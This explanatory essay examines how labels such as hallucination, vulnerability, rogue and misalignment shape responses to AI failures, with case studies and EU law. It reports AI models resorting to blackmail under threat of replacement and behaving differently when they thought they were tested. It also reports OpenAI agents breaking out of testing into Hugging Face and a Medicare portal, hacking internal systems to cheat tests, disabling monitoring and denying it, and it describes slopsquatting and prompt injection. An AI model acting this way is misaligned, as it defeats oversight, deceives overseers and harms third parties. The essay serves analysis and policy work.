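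Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the models almost never resorted to blackmail. In another version, the researchers prompted the model to consider whether it was in a test. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% when it concluded that it was being tested.

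That last comparison weakens the suggestion that the model was just playing along with an obvious test. But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, so another difference between the runs may explain part of the gap.

Lynch and colleagues said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also admitted that the scenario was artificial, because it placed the important facts close together and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. The percentages therefore describe what models did under those conditions, and an employer can't use them to estimate how likely its own email assistant is to blackmail anyone.

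In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute made a broader criticism. They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, in which researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily saw human traits in animals. The criticism about anecdotes fits Anthropic's study less well than some others, because that study had many runs and a comparison condition. The warning about human traits is harder to answer, because "blackmail" and "insider" both suggest a person with a motive, while the study measured only what the models wrote and did.

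*Insider threat* is quite a good guide to defence. A company can treat an agent as it would a new employee, giving it no more access than its task needs, keeping a record of what it does and requiring a second approval for anything drastic. The comparison fails for deterrence, because a model has no salary to lose and no fear of prison. It also fails when a company runs many copies of a model, because they may all react to the same situation in the same way, while large numbers of employees seldom share one grudge.

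The term "insider threat" also became narrower when it was applied to language models. An agent that deleted a hospital's files by mistake would be an insider threat under CISA's definition, but few people who remember the blackmail study would think of that case first.

Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) describes a real case. OpenAI found that its agents had hacked parts of its internal systems, either to cheat on tests or to gain more freedom of movement. The agents were insiders in the sense that mattered to security engineers, because OpenAI had given them access and they used it against the company. Engineers looking for self-preservation, the motive in Anthropic's scenario, could easily have missed a motive as ordinary as doing well on tests.

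### Naming the break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious of these incidents became public in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, the models left the test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The headline of one early report, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026), describes OpenAI's intention but not what directed the models. OpenAI hadn't meant its models to leave the test, but the models took a series of steps to get into the other company's systems, so it isn't obvious that they did so by mistake.

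Official bodies used different terms for the incident. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, wrote that the models "accessed" Hugging Face during testing that had "demonstrated advanced AI-enabled cyber exploitation techniques", which makes the break-in sound somewhat like an achievement. In August a group of US states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, and the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) used "intrusion" and "unauthorized". Both words describe what happened to the owner of the computers and leave open what anyone intended. A September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) called the agents' activity a "rogue operation", a term that suggests espionage.

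### Was the wiki incident research or security?

In May and June, OpenAI's agents had also written about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers to share answers to the tasks they had been set. OpenAI says it disclosed the Hugging Face breach the day after it happened, but it acknowledged the wiki incident only in September, after outside researchers published a report on it. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company explained that it had treated misalignment "largely as a research question", to be described in research publications, whereas it had handled the Hugging Face breach as a conventional security incident.

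This is unusually direct evidence that a category affected a decision, because the company gave the category as its reason. But the events differed in more than name, since only the one at Hugging Face compromised another company's infrastructure. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki incident for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. The company may have based its decision on the category, or only used it afterwards as a respectable explanation.

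MLex clearly misread the same announcement. OpenAI had promised a framework for reporting misalignment, including cases that look nothing like a security incident. *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (MLex, 2026) summarised this as a plan to report cyberattacks by escaped agents, and described the earlier episode as "a hack of Wikipedia in Germany". The agents had been posting on the site, which was not Wikipedia. MLex covers regulation for professionals, so some readers may have had to act on the summary. However, a hurried writer could have misread the announcement whatever terms it used.

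When OpenAI published its framework on 16 September, Fried and Sabin's article called the six new cases "safety incidents" in its headline and "misalignment incidents" in its web page title. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* (2026) put its description of the behavior in quotation marks.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of a public model was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

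Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address for public reports of security flaws. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and then spent several days confirming that the vulnerability was real. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

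The phrase was accurate, and the email went on to explain what the model had done. But a vulnerability report normally comes from someone who has found a flaw and wants the owner to fix it. This one came from the company whose agent had used the flaw nearly three months earlier. Services Australia's staff handled it as a vulnerability report, sorting and checking it. An email that opened by admitting a break-in might have reached senior officials sooner. But the choice of inbox explains the delay at least as well, and the documents don't show which was the cause.

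Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI notified the government. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that "our models took actions we did not intend". Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles spoke of "misaligned behavior" and compared the data to something behind a low fence. "This AI agent scaled the fence," he said, adding that "it was unintended. It wasn't asked to."

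Marles was describing two intentions at once, the company's and the agent's. The company hadn't asked for a break-in, but the agent didn't break in by accident. If a hospital asks an assistant for a report and the assistant breaks into a filing cabinet to write it, the assistant intended the burglary even though the hospital didn't. Whether a model can intend anything is disputed, but this agent broke in after another agency's system had refused it data, and the word "unintended" makes that easy to forget.

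Journalists used stronger words. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) both used "hacked", and Forlini also called it a "rogue AI incident". By 29 September OpenAI had changed its own wording. Less than three weeks after reporting a flaw in somebody else's server, it apologised for its own agents' breach. It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" in a blog post quoted in Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026).

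On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, and told reporters that notifying an organisation did not mean there had been a security incident. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, explained the company's phrase "misaligned model activity" as AI systems behaving "in undesired ways", which is broad enough to include a chatbot that gives the wrong drug dose. The same day Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, reported "rogue activity" on other government sites, and said that some of it might not have come from OpenAI's agents.

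In October, OpenAI rated two newly disclosed incidents "critical" (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Security teams use that word to decide what to deal with first. Later that month, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described agents that had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, including one that then denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be benign over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

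| Word or phrase | Who used it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| "Security vulnerability" | OpenAI, to Services Australia | The agency's server has a flaw, which the agency should fix |
| "Actions we did not intend" | OpenAI, in public | The company meant no harm, whatever the agent was trying to do |
| "Misaligned behavior" | Marles | Something is wrong with the model, so its developer should correct it |
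| "Breach" | Information Age and ABC News | Somebody got past a protection, on purpose or not |
| "Hacked" | SBS News and Forlini | The agent broke in deliberately |
| "Rogue" | Forlini, Transluce and the senator | The agent disobeyed, so its developer may look like another victim |
| "Misbehavior" | The headline of Huamani and Burke | A lapse, milder than a crime |
| Over-persistence | OpenAI, on the October cases | A useful trait went too far, and more training may reduce it |

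*Rogue* and *over-persistence* differ the most in meaning. *Rogue* implies that the agent has turned against its employer, while *over-persistence* implies that it is trying too hard to please. Both words imply a guess about the cause, which OpenAI admitted it didn't know. *Breach* is less vivid but requires fewer assumptions, because an investigator can establish that an agent got past a protection without knowing why.

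The milder words don't seem to have protected OpenAI much in Australia. Albanese said an inquiry would consider whether the company could face criminal charges, even though his deputy had called the break-in unintended. However the law treats intent, ministers evidently did not take "unintended" to mean that nobody was responsible.

The two vocabularies are also mixing. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a cyber security agency, used the phrase "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour" for an AI assistant that had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. It might have used security terms such as unauthorised access or loss of integrity. A month later OpenAI, which has an alignment team, described its agent's conduct to Services Australia as a security vulnerability.

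### How good is the evidence of misunderstanding?

Joseph Thacker, who writes about AI security, argued in *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues* (2023) that *AI safety*, *AI security* and *AI red teaming* "mean different things to different people", and that this hampers students, job applicants and online communities. He may well be right, but this is one practitioner's impression, and he gives no example of a job applicant who was misled.

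Thacker's definitions illustrate the misreading better than his argument does. He defines alignment as "Prevent AI from killing us", which leaves out most of what alignment researchers do with today's chatbots. He also uses AI security as the general term that includes alignment and safety. Qi and colleagues point out that Hendrycks and colleagues (2021) did the reverse and placed many security problems within AI safety.

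The evidence that the two groups work apart is firmer than the evidence that they misread each other. Sinha and colleagues reviewed papers on AI red teams and cybersecurity red teams and found that the two sets described different targets. American funders have paid for safety and security research through separate programmes. The organisers of a 2021 workshop on machine learning noted that the two communities had different perspectives and asked them to collaborate. This separation makes researchers more likely to misread each other's work when they encounter it, but they may also encounter it less often.

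Researchers could easily test whether this confusion matters by showing security and alignment researchers the same sentence, such as "the monitor is a trusted model", and asking what it means and what they would do about it. Different interpretations would be a nuisance if both groups would still act the same way, but a hazard if they led one group to give the monitor more access than the other would.

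Security and alignment researchers might remain separate even if they agreed on definitions. The nuclear industry has long distinguished safety from security, and separate treaties cover the two. But Qi and colleagues note that in 2023 the International Atomic Energy Agency was still suggesting that the nuclear safety and security communities would benefit from sharing more knowledge.

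## Do the words change which risks get attention?

Companies and governments often respond differently to failures with different names, but it is harder to show that the names cause the difference. If they do, changing only a failure's name would change who has to deal with it, how much money they get or how quickly they act.

The competing explanation is that a company first decides what to do about a failure and then chooses a name that suits the decision. It would base that decision on what a repair would cost, whether a repair is possible and whether a court might hold it liable. On this view, a company that puts jailbreaks out of scope because it can't prevent them would give them no more attention if it called them something else.

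Cost and labels can each explain how the same company handles risks at different times. Suppose managers keep hallucinations out of the security queue to save money, and write this rule into a form. Two years later, an employee who has never heard the managers' reasons may use the form to turn away a dangerous report because it is labeled a hallucination.

### The package that didn't exist

Programmers install packages of ready-made code from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A coding assistant often suggests a package and the command to install it, but sometimes the package doesn't exist.

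The command usually fails. But anyone with an email address can register a new name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. An attacker can ask an assistant many questions, note the names it invents and upload malicious code under one of them. The next programmer who follows the assistant's advice will install that code. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the name *slopsquatting*, after *typosquatting*, in which attackers register misspellings of popular names.

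*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on programming questions and checked the packages they recommended against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that didn't exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The study also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each, because an attacker needs the same name to come up again. The models repeated 43% of the names in all ten runs and 39% in none.

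Newer models have improved unevenly. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned didn't exist. That is about the same rate as commercial models in 2024, and the one open model was no longer much worse than the others. All five models invented the same 104 names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach the customers of several companies. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a much higher average for Python, 24.7%, across eight models, some of them very small.

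Attackers have registered few of these names. Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, someone registered 25, or about 1%, within roughly six months. At least one of the 25 contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers and defenders also reserve such names. At least 23 names that the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

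It is also uncertain how many programmers install the packages that an assistant invents. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes how Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under one such invented name, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts can include automated systems as well as people.

### What each label records

Hypothetical figures show how the label could matter. Suppose an assistant makes 200,000 suggestions a day, 0.5% of them name an invented package, and programmers try to install 2% of those. That gives 1,000 invented packages and 20 exposures a day. In each exposure, a programmer's computer will run whatever somebody has registered under the invented name.

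| Label | What the record shows | What changes when attackers register the names |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | An error rate of 0.5% | The rate falls, because the packages now exist |
| Vulnerability | No defect in the assistant, which nobody has broken into | The registry gains malicious packages to remove |
| Hazard | 20 exposures a day, with an estimate of the harm | There are still 20 exposures, but they now do harm |

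Testers usually define a hallucinated package as one that is missing from the registry, so a made-up name stops counting as an error once someone registers it. Spracklen and colleagues acknowledge that malicious packages already on their list would have lowered their measured rates. Churilov avoids the problem by checking whether each package existed when the model named it. *PackMonitor* (2026) calls the failure both a "factuality hallucination" and an "attack vector", and aims to eliminate it by monitoring a model as it writes. Even if a model never named a missing package, it could still recommend a malicious one that is in the registry.

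The hazard figure can also rise while the error rate falls. If the error rate halved to 0.25% but the assistant was used three times as often, exposures would rise from 20 to 30 a day. A manager who saw only the error rate would think the problem was shrinking, even if the word *hallucination* had no connotations.

Researchers have reported package names invented by language models to both model developers and package registries. Spracklen and colleagues informed OpenAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, which all replied that they would consider the research for future models. Churilov sent the names that all five models in the study had invented to PyPI's security team, which replied that its rules allowed 41 of them to be registered. npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports, and its support portal sent reports of this kind to a bug bounty programme unsuited to academic disclosure.

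The model companies' response sounds less urgent than one would expect for a vulnerability, but the problem was harder for them to fix than for a registry, which can block a package name. They have to change what their models tend to write. When Spracklen and colleagues retrained one model on valid examples, its rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but its score on a standard coding test fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. Few companies would accept such a large drop in coding performance to fix the problem, whatever they called it.

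Cheaper measures help less reliably. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, adding retrieved information to the prompt reduced the average hallucination rate from 24.7% to 11.5%, while some other methods increased it. The case shows that labels record different things and that organisations responded differently, but cost, rather than the labels, could explain the responses.

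### Scoring a threat and scoring a harm

A label can also determine how an organisation scores a failure. An invented package name would have a CVSS severity score of zero before anyone registered it. If an analyst treated a malicious installation as a vulnerability that gave the attacker full control of the programmer's computer, the score under version 3.1 would be 8.8 out of 10 (5.87 for impact plus 2.84 for ease of exploitation, rounded up). That score doesn't depend on how often exposures happen, so it would be the same for 20 a day as for one a year.

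Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) gives a severity score of 7.1 to a flaw that let attackers manipulate Copilot's summaries through instructions hidden in emails or files. The score reflects a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and the fact that the victim has to take some action. It does not account for how many people would read a misleading summary.

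DREAD, an older scheme associated with Microsoft, does use numerical ratings. Its letters stand for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. In a common version, an analyst rates each from 0 to 10 and takes the average. An analyst who gave the malicious package 8, 4, 9, 3 and 9 would get 6.6. A colleague who rated damage 5 and discoverability 4, but agreed on the rest, would get 5.0.

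Khlaaf objects to using threat scores for the harms that AI systems cause, as some proposals for AI bug bounties do. The scores rate individual vulnerabilities, so they can miss hazards that come from a system's design. They are also based on the assumption that the system needs protection from its surroundings, when the concern may be the harm it does to them. Khlaaf adds that the scores are subjective and that their inventors did not develop them with academic rigour.

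When a model gives an honest parent the tenfold paracetamol dose, nobody is exploiting anything or looking for a flaw, so an analyst might reasonably enter zero for exploitability and discoverability. The DREAD score could then reach at most 6, even if the dose was fatal and every parent received the same answer.

Khlaaf recommends rating hazards with a matrix based on a US military safety standard. The analyst rates each hazard on four levels of severity, from catastrophic to minor, and five levels of frequency, from frequent to improbable. A fatal overdose is catastrophic whether or not anyone intended it. The analyst rates the hazard again after each safety measure until no unacceptable risk remains.

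The matrix is also subjective, because the rating depends on whether the analyst counts exposures per suggestion or per day. Twenty exposures in 200,000 suggestions is one in 10,000, which is below the band that Khlaaf calls "occasional", but 20 exposures a day is frequent by ordinary standards.

The better argument for the matrix is that it covers both accidents and attacks. Khlaaf treats a threat as a kind of hazard, which fits the invented package well, because the assistant makes an unintentional error and an attacker then exploits it.

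### What Microsoft rates, and what it doesn't

Microsoft publishes a classification that its security staff use to judge reports about AI systems. A prompt injection is "critical" if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim clicking on anything. If the victim has to click, it is "important", the next level down. An altered image that has the same consequences gets the same ratings, so the name of the technique makes no difference in this part of the classification.

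Microsoft lists content problems separately, including hate speech, encouragement of self-harm, unequal treatment of social groups and help with biological weapons. It decides only whether reports of these problems are in scope for investigation, and does not rate their severity. A reply that encourages a user's suicide can be in scope, but readers cannot use the published scale to compare it with a data leak.

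The separate list reflects a wider reluctance among AI companies to accept content problems as vulnerabilities. An earlier guide for Microsoft, by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), supplemented the company's existing scale for traditional security flaws. Microsoft could therefore rate AI security problems on an existing scale, but it may have had no scale for content problems. If so, the category itself would have affected how problems were treated. A simpler possible explanation is that staff can check whether an attacker obtained someone's email, whereas the harm done by a hateful reply depends on who reads it. Microsoft says that this is an emerging area and its standards may change.

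Some failures fit neither part well. Microsoft lists false content as a concern if someone created it "with the intent to deceive or manipulate public understanding". The wrong dose and the invented package involve no such intent, and there is no attacker until somebody registers the package. Microsoft says the list is incomplete and that it may classify other problems at its discretion, so staff could still accept a report about either failure.

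### Crime as a beast or a virus

Psychologists have tested more directly whether a word can change what people want done. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. Both reports gave the same statistics. Asked what the city should do, 74% of the beast group favoured enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others preferred social reform.

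A second experiment changed only one word, and the figures were 71% and 54%. The two effects are about 0.18 and 0.16 on Cohen's *w*, a standard measure of effect size where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium. Only 3% of the students in the original experiment named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report.

The effect did not appear in every version of the experiment. Thinking of a synonym for *beast* or *virus* before reading a report without the metaphor made no difference. When people chose what to investigate next, 40% of the beast group chose policing or punishment, compared with 22% of the virus group, but the difference disappeared when the metaphor came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor works by shaping how people interpret what they read afterwards. Their 2013 follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence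 Reasoning*, also found an effect when people chose from a list of policies.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce this effect. They ran four experiments and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". The first three experiments were too small to detect a small effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026 participants. On a scale from 0 (reform) to 2 (enforcement), the average in the fourth was 1.05 for people who read "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". In the two experiments that asked for people's views beforehand, reading about crime moved them towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

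Thibodeau and Boroditsky, the original researchers, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one of the answers had changed its meaning. People saw neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to reform by 2014. When the researchers counted the programmes as reform, the effect reappeared in the largest of the four experiments. Recoding data after a failed replication invites suspicion, since researchers can usually find some coding that helps them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's new experiment with 521 people is more persuasive because it left out the disputed answer and still found an effect.

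Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication, with a one-tailed *p* of 0.034. But they had left out the quarter of answers that recommended enforcement and reform equally. When they counted those answers as the original study had, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Together, the experiments suggest that a metaphor can have a small, fragile effect on some judgements.

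### Would it work on an engineer?

The participants were students and paid online participants who spent a few minutes considering a fictional city, and their answers had no consequences. An engineer who sorts security reports has technical details, written criteria and colleagues who may disagree, all of which should weaken the influence of a single word. But engineers who sort many reports quickly may rely on the title. The experiment on what to investigate next suggests that a report titled "attack" might lead them to look for an intruder before they check whether honest users have the same problem.

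Experiments on related metaphors come only slightly closer to answering this question. *Does the COVID-19 war metaphor influence reasoning?* is about describing a disease as an enemy, and *Communicating telecom fraud risk in anti-telefraud messages* is about metaphors in warnings about phone fraud. Fraud warnings are written for possible victims, whereas reports that use the word *vulnerability* are written for the people who decide what to repair. There seems to be no published experiment in which such people judged the same AI failure under different names.

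The crime experiments also leave out company procedures, which may be the most important part of the process. Calling a failure a *vulnerability* can determine which queue it goes into, which scoring system applies and what deadline it gets. This could happen even if the metaphor didn't affect how any engineer thought, so finding no framing effect among engineers would not show that labels don't matter.

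### An experiment that could decide it

Researchers could write one report about an invented package, giving the number of exposures and a lawyer's opinion on the company's liability. They would randomly vary whether the report called the failure a hallucination, a vulnerability, a hazard or simply a wrong package name and, independently, whether it estimated the repair at two days' work or six months'. People who sort such reports for a living would each choose a responsible team, a deadline and a budget.

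If labels matter, the answers will differ between labels even when the cost of repair is the same, whereas if the rival explanation is right, they will follow the cost and hardly change with the label. Researchers would need roughly 110 people per label to detect a gap as large as the original one between beast and virus. A gap half that size is more plausible for experts, but detecting it would take about 440 people per label, which would make recruitment difficult.

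A company could run a more realistic version of this experiment on reports that fit more than one category. Staff would first write down the label they would have chosen and their estimate of the repair cost, which would show how closely labels normally follow cost. A computer would then assign each report a label at random. The label would also determine the queue for half of the reports, and the rest would all go to one queue. A separate team would read every report on the day it arrived, so that the experiment didn't delay the response to dangerous failures. If the label affected the response only when it determined the queue, the company could fix the problem by changing its form, without replacing the word "hallucination".

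## How do laws and standards define these terms?

Several recent laws and standards use one word for both accidents and attacks, or use a word in a sense that would surprise an engineer. A confusing definition in a statute is harder to fix than a label on a company's reporting form, because amending the statute may take years. People who misjudge a legal definition can also face fines or prison. The ambiguity is clear from the texts, but there are few documented cases in which it changed a decision, partly because many of the rules are new or don't apply yet.

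### Vulnerable people and vulnerable systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses *vulnerabilities* for weaknesses in people as well as in machines. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The ban covers systems with the "objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour in this way, so a company could break it unintentionally. This could happen if training rewarded a sales chatbot for every loan it arranged, and the chatbot learned to press lonely pensioners hardest. *Exploit* here is closer to its meaning in reinforcement learning than to its meaning in security.

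Article 15 concerns high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. They must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities, so this requirement does assume an attacker. The article then names the dangers that developers should address where appropriate:

| Term in Article 15 | Meaning | Example in a hospital |
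|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulating the training data | Someone adds false doses to the training records |
| Model poisoning | Manipulating a ready-made component before training | Someone tampers with a model that the hospital downloads and builds on |
| Adversarial examples, or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | Someone alters a scan so that the model misses a tumour |
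| Confidentiality attacks | The Act gives no definition | Someone extracts patients' details from the model |
| Model flaws | The Act gives no definition | Unclear |

Using "vulnerable" for both people and programs is unlikely to confuse readers, and there is no sign that it has caused trouble. "Model flaws" is a bigger problem because a flaw is not an attack. The law firm Lewis Silkin reads the whole list as weaknesses that malicious people may exploit, and says the Act does little to explain them. A developer could just as reasonably read "model flaws" as covering a model that gives wrong doses to honest users.

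Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act probably covers non-adversarial failures in the paragraph that requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) places these failures under the Act's robustness requirement and failures with adversarial causes under its cybersecurity requirement. So when machine learning researchers call a classifier robust because it withstands adversarial examples, they are describing what the Act treats as cybersecurity.

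Article 15 of the EU AI Act mentions neither prompt injection nor jailbreaks. A prompt injection, such as an instruction hidden in a doctor's letter, fits the article's wording fairly well because it is an input that a third party designed to make the model err. A jailbreak by a paying customer fits less well, because the customer has permission to use the system and is not obviously an unauthorised third party.

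These ambiguities have had no legal effect so far because Article 15 doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators gave missing technical standards as one reason. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had been published by then. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* describes a draft cybersecurity standard that repeats Article 15's list, including "model flaws", and offers objective criteria for judging whether a protection is adequate. The engineers who finish that standard may have to resolve the ambiguities in Article 15.

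### Legislators narrow "safety"

The Omnibus also changed what *safety* means in the term "safety component", which matters because AI can count as high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product. The original definition included any component with a "safety function", but didn't say what a safety function was. A component now has one if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or efficiency doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

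An infusion pump might contain three AI components. One stops the pump when a dose exceeds the maximum, so it is a safety component. Another rearranges the screen to suit each nurse, so it is not one. The third fills in the patient's weight. The manufacturer may sell this as a convenience, but a wrong weight could lead to an overdose, so it is probably a safety component too.

This is a documented effect of an unclear term, because the legislators said that the old definition lacked the necessary clarity and risked making too many systems high-risk. They cited no company that had misclassified a product, so the evidence is about how the law was drafted, not how it had been applied. The change also reverses some of the concept creep that Fearnley and Habli described. In this part of the Act, *safety* means roughly what it means to a safety engineer, while bias and discrimination come under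 fundamental rights.

### A ban that covers jailbreaks without naming them

Since 2 December 2026 the Omnibus has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer can break the ban without intending its system for this purpose if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", getting it takes no significant technical modification, and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

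The legislators list refusal training and filters among the possible safeguards, and they expect developers to allow for foreseeable ways around them, including jailbreaks, though the regulation doesn't use that word. Developers must also correct misuse that people report to them. Piao and colleagues found that many bug bounty policies exclude jailbreaks for lack of security impact. A company that discarded a jailbreak report on those grounds could miss information it has a legal duty to act on. No such case has come to light, since the ban is only days old.

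The legislators described the event, so they didn't have to choose among researchers' definitions of *jailbreak*. They were less careful with *red-teaming*, which the Omnibus doesn't define. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles), the ban on abuse material should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law allows a defence. Someone who tests an image generator this way might otherwise commit a serious crime, so it could matter a great deal whether a court accepts that the activity was red-teaming.

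### What "adversarial testing" is for

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to carry out and document "adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The Act does not define the term, but an annex gives red teaming as an example. *Adversarial* describes the testers' method, and the risks they look for may not involve an adversary. A separate duty in the same article requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on.

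The Code of Practice of July 2025, which the European Commission endorsed as a way to comply, explains these duties in a chapter called "Safety and Security". The chapter sets separate commitments for safety and security. Safety mitigations include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and must withstand jailbreaking. Security mitigations protect the model from theft and unauthorised access. This division follows the direction of harm, as Khlaaf's does, whereas Lin and colleagues would put both jailbreaking and theft under security.

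The Code's measures against insider threats cover dishonest staff, sabotage by models, and attempts by models to copy themselves out of the company. A model can therefore be both the asset that security engineers protect and an insider threat to that asset.

The classification of a serious incident also affects how quickly a developer must report it. The Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. A dispute over whether an event was a breach could therefore change the deadline, although no public case shows this. The Code is voluntary, and the European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards bring a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

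### Is a jailbreak an "actively exploited vulnerability"?

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and hardware on the EU market. The Omnibus ties it to the AI Act, because high-risk systems that meet the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act will count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. Most of its rules start in December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" in their products since 11 September 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives the deadlines:

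1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation.
2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available.

The regulation itself also accepts a mitigating measure at the last step, which makes the rule workable for prompt injection, since manufacturers often can't fix it completely. Addleshaw Goddard (2026), a law firm, says that a customer complaint or a media report can start the 24-hour period. If a support desk filed an attack as a hallucination, the 24 hours might run out before anyone in security saw it.

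The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and under EU law a cyber threat can be an accident. The reporting duty is narrower and applies only when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A later regulation on when authorities may delay forwarding reports repeats this definition (European Union, 2026). A recital describes a security breach that affects users or other people, and exempts flaws found through good-faith testing.

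The product must also fall within the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers software together with any remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and the software needs for one of its functions. A chatbot app on a phone should be covered, along with the model on the company's servers, but a chatbot that exists only as a website may not be.

Assuming that the product qualifies, the definition gives roughly these results:

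| Event | Must the manufacturer report an actively exploited vulnerability? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot gives an honest parent a tenfold dose | No, because there is no malicious actor |
| A customer jailbreaks a chatbot into writing insults | Almost certainly not, because it breaches nobody's security |
| A criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a fraud | Doubtful, because the actor is malicious but bad advice may not be a security breach |
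| A stranger's hidden text gets an assistant to send out a user's emails | Probably yes |
| A researcher demonstrates the same attack in good faith | No |
| An AI agent breaks into a product although nobody asked it to | Unclear, because the agent may not be a "malicious actor" |

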